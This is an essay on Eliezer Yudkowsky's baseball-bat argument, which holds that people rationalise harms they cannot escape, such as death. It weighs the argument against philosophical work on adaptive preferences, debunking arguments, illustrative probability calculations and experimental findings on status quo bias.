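# The baseball-bat argument: do people invent reasons to value a harm they cannot escape?

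## The argument and where it came from

The baseball-bat argument concerns how far to trust people who praise a harm they cannot escape. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, put it forward in 2007. He claimed that if people were hit on the head with a baseball bat every week, they would soon find reasons to approve of it, while people who were not being hit would refuse to start. He applied the same reasoning to death. Everyone has to die, and many people say this is good in some way, but he thought someone who did not have to die would turn down the supposed benefits.

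Serious people hold the view that Yudkowsky was attacking. Leon Kass, an American bioethicist, argued in a 2003 book for the "virtues of mortality". As *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality* recounts, Kass holds that everyone is better off for having a finite life, including those who do not realise it. He praises mortality, the condition of being bound to die, which living people already have. He does not praise premature deaths or the event of death itself. Yudkowsky's wording does not distinguish mortality from death, which causes some of the argument's problems.

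### A remark at lunch

The first version of the argument is an anecdote in *How to Seem (and Be) Deep* (Yudkowsky, 2007) about a Silicon Valley discussion group that met to talk about death. People spoke about the relatives and friends they had lost and about their own deaths. Yudkowsky was the only transhumanist present (transhumanists think people should use technology to get past biological limits such as ageing), and he took care not to be obnoxious about it.

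At one point a man named a benefit of death. Yudkowsky replied that, given human nature, people who got hit with a bat every week would "invent reasons" why this was a good thing, but anyone who was not getting hit would refuse it. Likewise, he said, an immortal would refuse to die to gain the benefit the man had named. When Yudkowsky later wrote up the exchange, he had forgotten the benefit and called it "benefit X". He could still report his whole reply because it works the same way against any benefit, and so contains nothing about whether this one was real.

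The man told him he was deep, and most of the post is about that compliment. Yudkowsky's explanation is that he had done the thinking long before. Whenever somebody defends an existing condition X by pointing to a benefit Y, he runs through four questions about as automatically as he breathes:

1. Is this the naturalistic fallacy? Yudkowsky seems to mean the step from "X is natural" to "X is good". (Philosophers also use the name for a different mistake, that of defining goodness in natural terms.)
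2. Is this status quo bias, that is, judging an option better than it is because it is the existing state of affairs?
3. Could we get Y without X?
4. If we had never heard of X, would we take it on in order to get Y?

The man with benefit X got question 4, and a woman in the same group got question 3. She had said that thinking about death made her kinder, because she now told people nice things without waiting. Yudkowsky called this a beautiful thought and said he hoped she would keep doing it "even if someday the threat of death is lifted from you". This reply seems to me too polite to count as an attack, but it is more damaging than the reply to the man. Yudkowsky grants that the benefit is real and doesn't need to explain why she believes in it, because her kindness is no argument for death if she can be kind without dying.

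Question 4 is the distinctive one. A general form of it, which will come up often, is the question to the unharmed, or whether someone who does not have a condition would take it on in exchange for its supposed benefits.

A companion essay, Yudkowsky's *The Meaning That Immortality Gives to Life* (2007), has a second version of the bat, in which philosophers discover that the blows toughen people, make them less afraid of smaller pains and make the days without a bat sweeter. The essay answers the bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had spoken in a debate about the meaning that death gives to life. Yudkowsky complained that Hurlbut had made no comparable effort to think of the meaning that immortality might give to it, and he suggested some himself. For example, he wrote that mortals should say kind things today because they may never meet again, while immortals should do so because they are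 bound to meet again.

### Harry and Dumbledore

Yudkowsky used the argument again in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction that ran online from 2010 to 2015. In chapter 39, Harry, a boy who thinks of himself as a scientist, argues about death with Albus Dumbledore, the 110-year-old headmaster of his school. The bat is now a truncheon, and the blow comes once a month. Harry adds a condition that was left unstated in the lunch remark: "no one could do anything about it". He says people praise the truncheon out of "cognitive dissonance, or in plainer English, sour grapes". Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash, which people can relieve by changing one of them. Harry says that in the case of death the clash comes from fear, because the thought of dying hurts so much that people have to explain it away.

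The question put to the unharmed also changes. At the lunch, an immortal considered dying for benefit X. In the novel, someone from a place where nobody has heard of death listens to a proposal that people should grow old and wrinkled and then cease to exist, and has the proposer taken to an asylum. This question is more loaded because it combines ageing with death, and a person could easily refuse to grow frail without objecting to dying eventually.

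Dumbledore says little about any benefits of death. He would neither hasten his own nor refuse it when it comes. He still enjoys watching his students grow, and he does not want to live so long that he stops enjoying it. He would not mind reaching a hundred and fifty, but two hundred years would be too much. He also does not want to outlive all his friends. He believes he will meet the people he has lost in an afterlife, so he does not see death as annihilation. He has also seen the dark wizard Voldemort commit murder to gain immortality, and he concludes that the fear of death warps people.

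Tedium and the loss of friends are drawbacks of a very long life that a person could weigh soberly, without sour grapes. On the number of years, Harry answers that people used to living four hundred would find a death at two hundred tragically early. Dumbledore also asks whether Harry truly wants all the things he plans to do with eternity, or only imagines them as he runs from death. Harry replies that life is not a list to tick off, which is a good point but doesn't answer the question. Dumbledore's suspicion is of the same kind as Harry's, since both explain an opinion by the fear behind it. If fear can lead people to praise death, it can presumably also lead them to overrate living for ever. Yudkowsky, who wrote both parts, gives Dumbledore no rebuttal to the truncheon speech itself. Dumbledore says only that he can see why Harry thinks so and that Harry has misunderstood him.

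### The fox, the dragon and the trance

"Sour grapes" comes from Aesop's fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. Mike Perry, a writer who favours immortality, had already used the fable against defenders of death in *Deconstructing Deathism* (Perry, 2013), an essay first published in the periodical *Physical Immortality* at the end of 2004. In the essay, the grapes stand for longer life. Perry defines deathism as the view that death is inevitable and final (the grapes are out of reach) and that people should see this in a positive light (the grapes are sour).

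Beyond the diagnosis, Perry spends most of the essay answering George Hart, who had written that "life can have meaning only if it must end". One of Hart's arguments was that an immortal must sooner or later wish to die, because anything that stays possible for an infinite time is certain to happen. Perry replies that this is true if the probability stays fixed, but not if it shrinks fast enough. Suppose the chance of a serious suicidal spell starts at one per cent a year and halves every century. The chance that such a spell ever comes is then about 77 per cent. If the yearly chance halves every thirty years instead, the total is about 35 per cent. Perry also admits to a personal stake, since he is among those who hope that death can be escaped.

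Advocates of longer life were already discussing the idea. Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (2002) describes a planet whose people have to feed themselves to an unbeatable dragon. Orators explain that the dragon has its place in the natural order, or that ending up in its stomach is part of being human. Most people, though, cope by not thinking about it, a reaction that the bat argument leaves out. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wrote in *Aubrey de Grey Responds*, a 2005 magazine reply to critics, that most of society was in a "pro-aging trance". He was more forgiving in Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007), published two months after Yudkowsky's post. There he wrote that as long as nobody can do anything about ageing, it makes psychological sense to convince oneself that it is for the best and get on with life.

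Yudkowsky's main addition to Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes is a person who isn't hit with the bat, whose judgment we can compare with that of someone who is. The fable has no such character to check the fox's verdict against.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never set the argument out formally. A fair reconstruction runs:

1. People who are stuck with a harm come to praise it, whether or not it is good.
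2. People who do not have the harm would refuse it, even in exchange for the benefits that the others name.
3. Death is like the bat in the respects that matter.
4. So praise of death is not good evidence that death is good.

Line 4 is a conclusion about evidence, and it can be stated exactly using probability. Let G be the claim that death is good for people, and P the fact that many people praise it. How far P supports G depends on the ratio Pr(P | G) / Pr(P | not G), which is how likely the praise would be if death were good, divided by how likely it would be if death were not. If people praise whatever they cannot escape, this ratio is close to 1, and hearing the praise should hardly change anyone's mind about G. This requires a strong form of premise 1, on which people would praise death about as often if it were not good as they would if it were. A weaker form, on which some people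 would praise it anyway, is not enough.

A ratio of 1 also leaves G as probable as before. Yudkowsky believes something much stronger, that death is "a pointless tragedy which people rationalize", but the bat argument does not establish this. The argument does not refute any particular reason that a defender of death may give, either. One of the first commenters on the post, bw, recognised this. After saying that the best thing about life is that we die, bw asked whether this was just rationalising something unavoidable, and answered that it was not if one could explain why it was so. Another commenter diagnosed Stockholm syndrome. Personal exchanges of that sort settle nothing, and bw was right to complain that the idea should be treated as something that could be true or false.

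Premise 1 is an empirical claim about psychology, and it does not distinguish three things that could happen to a person who is repeatedly hit with the bat. She may stop wanting a week without blows because she cannot have one. This is an adaptive preference, a preference shaped by what is available to a person (the philosopher Jon Elster built a theory of these around the fable of the fox and the sour grapes). Or she may say that she approves of the blows because they toughen her, when she really approves because she has to put up with them. This is rationalisation, which means producing reasons for a view that is held because of something other than those reasons. Or she may come to suffer less. This is adaptation, a real change in how well a person lives or feels with a condition, as distinct from a change in what they say about it. All three can sound alike to a listener. But if she has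 adapted, her report that the blows are bearable is true, and dismissing it as sour grapes discards information about how she feels.

The scope of premise 1 is also unclear. A LessWrong post of December 2010, *Many of us are hit with a baseball once a month*, tested the premise on menstruation, which is painful for many women and recurs regularly. The post's author looked online for praise of it and found two practical lists of benefits, neither of which claimed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Commenters suggested that praise was scarce because the pill makes periods partly avoidable and because half the population visibly does fine without them. One commenter had heard periods praised as a rite of passage. One person's quick search is weak evidence either way. Accepting the commenters' explanations would also make premise 1 harder to test, because if it covers only harms that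 everybody shares and nobody can avoid, very few cases besides death remain.

Premise 2 can be tested for bats by asking people, but for death it is a prediction about people who do not exist. Yudkowsky also concedes in the companion essay that if Hurlbut were "sentenced to life", he would probably stop finding terrible things to say about immortality and look for nice ones. An immortal who refuses to die would then also be defending a condition he is stuck with, and status quo bias could explain his refusal as easily as the mortal's praise of death. The reversal test, which asks opponents of a change whether they would favour the opposite change, is one attempt to detect this bias. Yudkowsky answers that the two sides would behave differently. Some Deaf people reflect on the meaning of deafness, but he rarely ponders the meaning of hearing: "Only clouds must be searched for silver linings."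 This is a decent point about where people produce elaborate justifications, but it does not show that the things they justify are bad.

It is also unclear what the immortal is meant to be refusing. In the comments under the lunch story, Yudkowsky wrote that by "immortality" most people in the discussion meant something like a million years of life, and that he did not know how he felt about literally never dying. Refusing to die this afternoon, refusing ever to become mortal, and wanting to live forever are separate choices, and a sensible person might make only the first.

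Premise 3 is a judgement about likeness, so no survey or experiment could settle it. It depends on what death is and on what its defenders are praising. Someone hit with a bat survives to feel the pain and compare it with days that had no blow, whereas death leaves no such person. The benefits Kass claims are also meant to come from mortality, over the whole of a life, and may depend on it more closely than toughness depends on a bat. A commenter called Laura gave the example of marriage, where "till death do you part" would be a different promise between people who never died. Another commenter agreed that death shapes what some things mean to us, but denied that it is the reason life has any meaning at all.

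## What an adaptive preference is, and whether its origin discredits it

According to the bat argument, people praise death because they cannot escape it, and this origin discredits their praise. Philosophers have debated wants and opinions that arise in this way since the 1980s, and most of that debate starts from the fable of the fox and the grapes.

### The fox's mistake

In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Elster gave such wants their standard name, adaptive preferences. The title chapter opens with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, which ends with the question of whether belittling the grapes wasn't better than complaining.

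Elster was criticizing the form of utilitarianism on which a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is denied the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get any, so Elster concluded that the fox's preferences are a poor justification for denying him the grapes. Elster did not conclude that the grapes were sweet, and the bat argument's conclusion is just as modest.

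The philosopher Richard Holton adds, in a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, that if people's wants adapt without limit, anything anyone does will satisfy them, and a rule of satisfying wants gives no guidance. By that rule, a town that hits its people with a bat every week could score as well as one that doesn't.

Holton also notes that the fable does not quite fit the idea of an adaptive preference, because the fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour. He could instead have stopped wanting them while still thinking them sweet, which would have involved no mistake of fact. This distinction is easy to miss when the subject is death. "I don't want to live to two hundred" expresses a preference, but "life would be meaningless without death" states a belief, which could be false even if nobody wanted to live to two hundred. Yudkowsky's bat victims "invent reasons", so they resemble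 La Fontaine's fox more than a fox who has only stopped wanting the grapes.

Invented reasons need not be outright falsehoods. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, some people go wrong by changing the content of the reasons that support their new preference. For example, a woman might always have said she wants a full life, meaning many decades of work and travel. After a bad diagnosis she still says so, but now she means a life with a fitting end. She may not notice that she has changed her mind, because the words are the same.

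### Telling sour grapes from wisdom

People are often wise to fit their wants to their circumstances. Another epigraph to Elster's chapter is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change, and Stoics and Buddhists train themselves to do the same. Elster called the deliberate version character planning. A character planner sees the limits on her options and works on her inclinations until she wants things she can have. Elster had no objection to this, but he did object to the fox's case, in which wants change through what he called a drive, a blind causal process that the fox is unaware of.

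Praise of death could come from either source. A person who has thought hard about mortality and trained herself to accept it is not repeating the fox's mistake, and if most praise of death were like hers, the bat argument would discredit little of it. So an observer needs some way to tell the two kinds of praise apart.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, found that none of Elster's attempts to distinguish the fox's change of heart from character planning works. Some only describe what usually happens, such as that the fox runs down what he cannot have while the planner builds up what she can. Elster also wrote that the fox's change is purely causal, but character planning presumably has causes too. The fact that the fox's change is unconscious is not enough either, because hardly anyone deliberately cultivates a desire to sleep at the end of the day, and nobody thinks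 the desire suspect for that reason.

Elster's most promising suggestion was that a planner's wants are governed by her wishes about what to want, such as a wish not to be tormented by grapes. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes. She also wishes she had no such disobedient wants, so she suppresses them. Her wishes about what to want govern her wants, yet her reluctance to do the dishes seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it.

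Colburn instead proposes a test of covert influence, under which a preference is suspect when the person cannot be aware of what explains it. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he realised he did so only because they were out of reach. But a character planner, who deliberately shapes her own preferences, can know exactly how she came to accept her situation and still accept it.

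This suggests a rough test for praise of death, which is whether people still hold the view after hearing the proposed explanation for it. De Grey's imagined citizen, who has convinced himself that ageing is for the best so that he can get on with life, would probably struggle to stay convinced after admitting why. Someone who says "I can't change this, and I live better for not resenting it" would have no trouble. The test is imperfect because people can also keep their view by rejecting the explanation, sometimes rightly.

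Learning can look like sour grapes as well. Someone who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city because she now knows what it offers, or because she has got used to it. Elster proposed to distinguish these cases by whether the change reverses. If she prefers the city because of what she learned there, she should still prefer it after moving back. An adaptive preference should reverse when her options do, just as the fox should want the grapes again once he can reach them.

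The bat case would be easy to test by stopping the blows for a year and then offering to resume them. If the people who praised the bat refused, their approval probably depended on having no choice. If many of them asked for the blows back, perhaps they had found a real benefit in them. A clean reversal would show that opinions follow the available options, but it would not settle which opinion was better. People also get used to new freedoms, and Yudkowsky conceded that someone sentenced to immortality would start looking for nice things to say about it. Nobody can run this test for death, because nobody has yet had the option of not dying.

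### People who do not complain

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum took up adaptive preferences because they were concerned about poverty. If governments measure how well people live by how satisfied they are, a beggar or a landless labourer who has learned to take pleasure in small mercies will seem to be doing fine. Sen's best-known illustration is a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, even though the widows were generally worse off.

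In their capability approach, Sen and Nussbaum proposed asking instead what people are able to do and be, for example whether they can eat properly, read, or move about safely. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes adaptive preferences as a reason many people give for not treating happiness as the whole of wellbeing. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argued that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, and defended a list of central capabilities that includes many things people have historically preferred not to grant women. Nussbaum has described meeting severely malnourished women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished.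 Afterwards, they petitioned the local authorities for water, electricity and a health visitor.

These cases are persuasive because the harm can be established without relying on what the women say. A doctor can detect malnutrition in a woman who considers herself well, and an observer can then explain why she doesn't complain. Nobody has a comparable test for whether mortality is good for people. Yudkowsky has only people's praise of mortality and a theory about its cause, so he cannot establish the harm first and then explain the praise.

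In a 2011 book on women's empowerment, the philosopher Serene Khader objected to portraying deprived people as dupes who cannot think for themselves. Khader observed that Nussbaum had relied more on striking examples than on a definition, and supplied a definition. The preferences that should worry outsiders are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably change if she had better conditions and a chance to examine them. Having such preferences does not imply that she lacks agency. A woman who eats last and least may have judged, correctly, that protesting would harm her more than the extra food would help. Khader concluded that aid workers should deliberate with her about what would improve her life rather than overrule her.

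Khader's point suggests another reason someone might praise the bat. If complaining would lose her friends and praise would do her no harm, she may say the blows toughen her without believing it. Her words are then poor evidence of the blows' value, but her judgement is sound. Some praise of death may be like this, since people often say consoling things about it to the bereaved. Yudkowsky's account, in which the victims convince themselves of the benefits, does not cover this case.

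A preference can also reflect a person's own interests fairly well and still be a poor guide for policy. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's own interests from those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires, and holds that only the first kind of unreliability makes a preference irrational. A woman of ninety may be quite right that she has lived long enough, but it does not follow that her contentment is a reason to deny other people a longer life.

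### When adapting is reasonable

Donald Bruckner, another philosopher, argued in 2009 that many preferences others had dismissed as sour grapes are rational. People's preferences ordinarily give them some reason to act, although stronger reasons can outweigh it, and most preferences depend in some way on past choices and available options. A woman who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to care more about teaching has an adaptive preference, but it would be odd to tell her to distrust it.

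Bruckner's test is whether a person would endorse her preference if she reflected on it, whether or not she has done so. Bruckner treats mistakes like the fox's false belief about the grapes separately, and admits that the notion of reflection needs more work. People can reflect and still endorse something incoherent, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but nobody could meet a requirement to have full information about every alternative. Even critics of adaptive preferences commonly give them some weight, and Breakey remarks in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss them entirely.

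Leon Kass, who defends the virtues of mortality, would surely pass Bruckner's test, since he has reflected on the matter at book length. But the test concerns whether a preference is a sound basis for the person's own choices. Passing it can justify someone in planning for eighty good years without longing for more. Kass makes the broader claim that mortality is good for everyone. His endorsement on reflection adds little support to that claim, because whatever pressure produced his first opinion could also have influenced the reflection.

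### Barnes on disability

Elizabeth Barnes has given the fullest reply to people who use adaptive preferences to dismiss what others say about their own lives, first in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) and then in the book *The Minority Body* (2016). Barnes's *Precis of The Minority Body* explains that the book defends the view that physical disability is neutral, meaning that it does not by itself make a life better or worse, although it may often or even always cause some harm. Part of the evidence is that many disabled people say they value being disabled. The obvious objection is that they have merely adapted their preferences to something they cannot change.

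Barnes's answer depends on what "adaptive" means. According to the philosopher Jessica Begon's review, *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), Barnes sets Elster's account aside because few of anyone's preferences would meet his standards of rationality. Under the definition she takes from Sen and Nussbaum, a preference is adaptive if limited options have changed it and the change is towards something suboptimal, meaning worse than the alternative.

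Barnes argues that having limited options isn't enough to discredit a preference, because everyone's body limits what they can do. Men cannot become pregnant, for example, and nobody says that a man who is happy to be a man has talked himself into it. To single out disabled people, a critic has to assume that disability is worse than the alternative, which is the point in dispute. Barnes also holds that the habit of dismissing disabled people's reports is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice.

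The charge of begging the question applies to the bat argument. If "adaptive" means "adapted to something bad", then anyone who calls praise of death adaptive has already assumed that death is bad and cannot use the label as a reason to believe it. Yudkowsky could avoid the charge by adopting Elster's definition, on which only the cause of the preference matters, but then calling the praise adaptive would not settle whether death is bad.

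The philosophers Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo largely agree with Barnes, but they point out in a review of *The Minority Body* that the reasoning also causes trouble for Barnes's own case. In their view, anyone who assumes that disabled people's preferences are not adaptive seems to be assuming that their situation is not suboptimal, which begs the question in the other direction. They suggest that perhaps neither side may use the testimony at all. If the same holds for death, people's praise of it supports neither Kass nor Yudkowsky.

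Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, doubts that the charge of proving too much will persuade a determined sceptic. The sceptic applies the explanation only to conditions she already thinks are bad, and she does not think being a man or being gay is bad. Marsh allows that she might be reasonable to believe the explanation privately, even though it would not help her in an argument with Barnes. Yudkowsky seems to be in the same position. Someone already convinced that death is a tragedy can reasonably explain away praise of it, but the explanation gives Dumbledore no reason to change his mind.

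Marsh also separates claims that people tend to confuse. Suppose Anita, who has been deaf from birth, says she is happy and values being deaf. Her experience makes her a good judge of that. If she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never had. A hearing man who is sure he would have been less happy deaf has the same problem. Someone who has been both hearing and deaf is better placed to compare the two, although the upheaval of losing one's hearing can lower wellbeing even if deafness itself does not.

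Nobody has been both mortal and immortal. A woman can tell us with some authority that she is content to be mortal, but she is guessing when she adds that immortality would have made her life worse. Yudkowsky is also guessing when he predicts what an immortal would refuse. Disability also raises a problem for asking unharmed people whether they would accept a harm for its benefits. Most people without a disability would presumably refuse to acquire one, whatever benefits they were promised, but if Barnes is right, their refusal is weak evidence of how disabled people's lives go.

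Marsh adds his own objection to the sceptic, and it should worry Yudkowsky more than the others. If ordinary psychological processes can hide from disabled people how badly their lives are going, the same processes are at work in everyone else. The philosopher David Benatar has argued on such grounds that nearly everybody overrates their life and that all lives are in fact very bad. Marsh thinks Benatar overstates the case, but that the sceptic about disability has no easy way to avoid that conclusion. Yudkowsky needs to avoid it too, because he thinks death is terrible largely because it takes away life. The main evidence that life is good is that living people say so, but none of them chose to be born. If being stuck with a condition makes praise of it worthless, their praise of life also loses much of its value. He could answer that people can leave life, though they cannot escape death,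 and that most choose to stay. That helps, but fear and attachment to others also keep people from leaving.

Believing everyone is still risky. In a review of Barnes, Begon objects that Barnes considers only the harm of wrongly diagnosing adaptive preferences and ignores the harm of never diagnosing them. Oppressed people who do not recognise their mistreatment may be denied redress on the grounds that no one complains.

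### What an origin proves

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is true or false merely because of where it came from. The reading on a bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms is no evidence of its owner's weight, but she may happen to weigh 70 kilograms.

A debunking argument is more careful. It makes a claim about what causes people to hold a belief, and a second claim that this cause would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If both claims are right, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it. The owner of the broken scale should go back to whatever she thought about her weight before she stepped on, but she should not conclude that she weighs something other than 70 kilograms.

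The bat argument against praise of death is a debunking argument. Someone who thinks on other grounds that death is probably good can accept that the praise is uninformative without changing their mind.

The origin of a preference also matters more when someone only reports it than when he argues for it. If a man says only that he is glad to be mortal, his listener has to rely on his word, and it is fair to ask what made him say it. If he argues that marriage vows would mean less between people who never died, she can examine the argument herself. His motives don't affect whether it is sound, just as a prisoner who wants to find errors in the case against him can still find real ones.

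Motives still affect how many arguments each side has. If thousands of clever people spend centuries looking for benefits of death and hardly anyone looks for benefits of immortality, there will be far more arguments for death, whichever side is right. This is the sound part of Yudkowsky's complaint about Hurlbut. A reader should judge the arguments on their merits, not by their number.

An outsider who has never been hit with the bat can assess the victims' arguments, but everyone who assesses arguments about death will die. If the pressure to approve of death is as strong as the bat argument assumes, it also acts on the people judging those arguments. Fear of death may push some of them the other way.

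### The argument in numbers

Some invented figures show how much each half of the bat argument can prove. Suppose a listener starts with even odds on whether a condition is good or bad for the people who have it. Suppose also that people praise 95 per cent of good conditions, and 90 per cent of bad ones that they cannot escape. When the listener learns that people praise this condition, the probability that it is good becomes

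0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The praise has moved her from 50 per cent to 51. If anything, it has made her slightly less inclined to think the condition bad.

Suppose people without the condition are asked whether they would accept it, and that it is equally likely to be good or bad before they answer. Suppose also that they would refuse 95 per cent of bad things. The strength of their refusal as evidence then depends on how often they refuse good things that are unfamiliar to them. If they refuse only 10 per cent of those, a refusal raises the probability that the condition is bad from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90 per cent. If they refuse 60 per cent, the probability rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61 per cent. The table adds a few variations with the same starting odds.

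| What the listener learns | How often this happens if the condition is good | How often this happens if it is bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have it praise it | 95% | 90% | 51% likely to be good |
| People who have it praise it | 95% | 60% | 61% likely to be good |
| People who have it do not praise it | 5% | 10% | 67% likely to be bad |
| People without it refuse it | 10% | 95% | 90% likely to be bad |
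| People without it refuse it | 60% | 95% | 61% likely to be bad |
| People without it refuse it | 90% | 95% | 51% likely to be bad |

The bat argument needs the strong form of premise 1 because, if people praised only 60 per cent of bad inescapable conditions, their praise would still be some evidence that a condition was good.

If nearly everyone praises what they are stuck with, the absence of praise is more informative than praise, and a condition that its own sufferers do not praise is probably bad. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a disorder that makes her bones break easily and who insists that it is not good, however much wisdom and love may come from living with it. Anyone who accepts premise 1 should give extra weight to testimony like this. They should also give extra weight to complaints from people who hate being mortal, although fear of dying might make people complain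 even if mortality were good for them.

The figures treat the praise for a condition as one piece of evidence, however many people join in. If fifty people praised it independently, each with a 95 per cent chance of doing so if the condition is good and a 90 per cent chance if it is not, their praise would raise the probability that it is good from 50 to about 94 per cent. But people learn what to say about death from each other, and on Yudkowsky's account they are all under the same pressure, so praise from fifty of them is only slightly stronger evidence than praise from one.

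The two halves of the bat argument can also be considered separately. Suppose the listener hears both the praise, at 95 against 90 per cent, and the refusal, and treats them as independent. The condition is then about 90 per cent likely to be bad if the unharmed rarely refuse good things, and 60 per cent likely if they often do. Nearly all the change in probability comes from the refusal. Premise 1 removes the evidence that death is not bad, but any positive case that it is bad has to come from premise 2 or from outside the argument.

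A listener's initial confidence also matters. One listener might be 80 per cent confident that mortality is good before she hears a refusal. Her confidence then falls to about 30 per cent if unharmed people refuse a tenth of the good things that are unfamiliar to them. If they refuse 60 per cent of such things, it falls only to about 72 per cent, and she can reasonably keep her opinion.

Psychologists could estimate these rates, at least for conditions whose value they can establish without relying on whether people praise or refuse them. They could look at how often people come to approve of things that are plainly bad and unavoidable, and how often people turn down unfamiliar things that others are glad to have. Death is harder to assess because someone has to decide which of those conditions it resembles.

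The bat example is persuasive partly because everyone knows roughly what a blow to the head is like. People who refuse one are therefore unlikely to be missing something good, and the figure of 10 per cent may even be too high. An immortal considering mortality might be as poorly informed as a hearing man considering deafness. Or he might not need to experience mortality to see what he would lose by dying, in which case his refusal would count for nearly as much as a refusal of the bat.

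## Tests for a bias towards the existing state

Premise 2 of the bat argument proves less if unharmed people also resist other changes. Economists have found that people strongly favour whatever they already have. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's argument, because people who don't get hit with bats are also used to their condition and may favour it for that reason.

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe an experiment in which students randomly received either a decorated mug or a large bar of chocolate and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although presumably about half would have chosen the other gift. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which would not be a mistake. They count a preference for the status quo as a bias only when it is inappropriate.

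### Keeping one's own power cuts

Hartman, Doane and Woo (1991), in *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo*, looked for this bias among Californian electricity customers. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including their existing service. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, report that customers with reliable power could choose the other group's service at a 30 per cent discount, and that customers with unreliable power could choose the better service for 30 per cent more.

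| Existing supply | Preferred their own package | Preferred the other group's package | Preferred one of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 60.2% | 5.7% | 34.1% |
| Unreliable | 58.3% | 5.8% | 35.9% |

Among the customers with reliable power, about ten chose to keep their service for each one who chose the cheap, unreliable package. An interviewer who spoke only to them might have concluded that the discount was poor compensation for the power cuts. The customers with unreliable power also favored what they already had by about ten to one, which would have suggested the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky's question to people who don't suffer the harm is like interviewing only one of these groups.

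The electricity packages, however, were close enough in value for sensible people to disagree about them, whereas people would refuse a blow to the head even without a bias towards the existing state. Customers with frequent power cuts may also have got used to them, and Kahneman and colleagues suggest that some may have found candlelit dinners romantic. If so, adaptation explains part of the result, and both groups may have been right about what suited them.

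Habituation cannot explain why people are reluctant to sell a mug they have only just received. At Simon Fraser University in Canada, the same economists gave mugs to some students and asked at what prices they would sell. The median lowest price they would accept was $7.12. Other students, the "choosers", had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather have a mug or the money. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the choosers valued the mug at only $3.12. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For small and moderate sums of money, people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

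If an immortal weighs losses double, he will refuse to become mortal unless the benefits are worth more than twice what he gives up. He would turn down benefits worth 150 to avoid a loss worth 100, because he counts the loss as 200. So mortality could be moderately better than what he has, even if he refuses it. Doubling hardly matters for the bat, where the toughness might be worth 5 and the harm from the blows might be 100. Nobody has measured the ratio for centuries of life, so two is only a rough guide.

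A chooser would be a better judge than a seller, but nobody is a chooser about mortality. Even the person imagined in Yudkowsky's fourth question, which is whether we would take on X if we had never heard of it, is in the seller's position. Someone who has never heard of death already has an endless life to lose, just as the sellers already had a mug.

An immortal could also be biased without offering the elaborate justifications that Yudkowsky looks for. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues recount, half of a class received pens. When later offered a choice, 56 per cent of the pen owners chose a pen over two chocolate bars, compared with 24 per cent of the others. The owners had not rated pens as more attractive than the others had, so they apparently just disliked giving theirs up. Even if Yudkowsky seldom ponders the meaning of hearing, he could still be biased when he judges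 deafness.

### Moving a parameter both ways

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect this bias in debates about human enhancement. Suppose someone thinks a safe way of raising human intelligence would do more harm than good, because cleverer people would get bored more easily or build deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether lowering intelligence would do more good than harm. If she says no, she is committed to the view that intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. She then has to explain why, and if she has no good reason, they suspect status quo bias.

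The rationale is that local optima are rare. If someone steps into an unfamiliar shower, it would be a coincidence for the tap to be where a small turn either way would make the water worse, unless somebody had set it for him. Nobody set most features of human life with our welfare in mind, so it would be a similar coincidence if any small change to one of them made us worse off.

Failing the test is only a reason to suspect bias, and some defenders of the existing state pass it. For example, if everyone became four inches taller, clothes and buildings would fit worse and nobody would gain much. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a decent reason to leave height as it is.

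One test would ask the victims of the bat whether they would prefer more or fewer blows. If a weekly blow toughens people, two a week should toughen them more, so those who praise the bat should explain why 52 blows a year are better than 104 or 26. This test doesn't require anyone who is unharmed. Yudkowsky instead asks whether someone who isn't being hit would want to be. His method also works for conditions that don't vary by degree, but it adds a second group of people, who have their own status quo and may be biased towards it.

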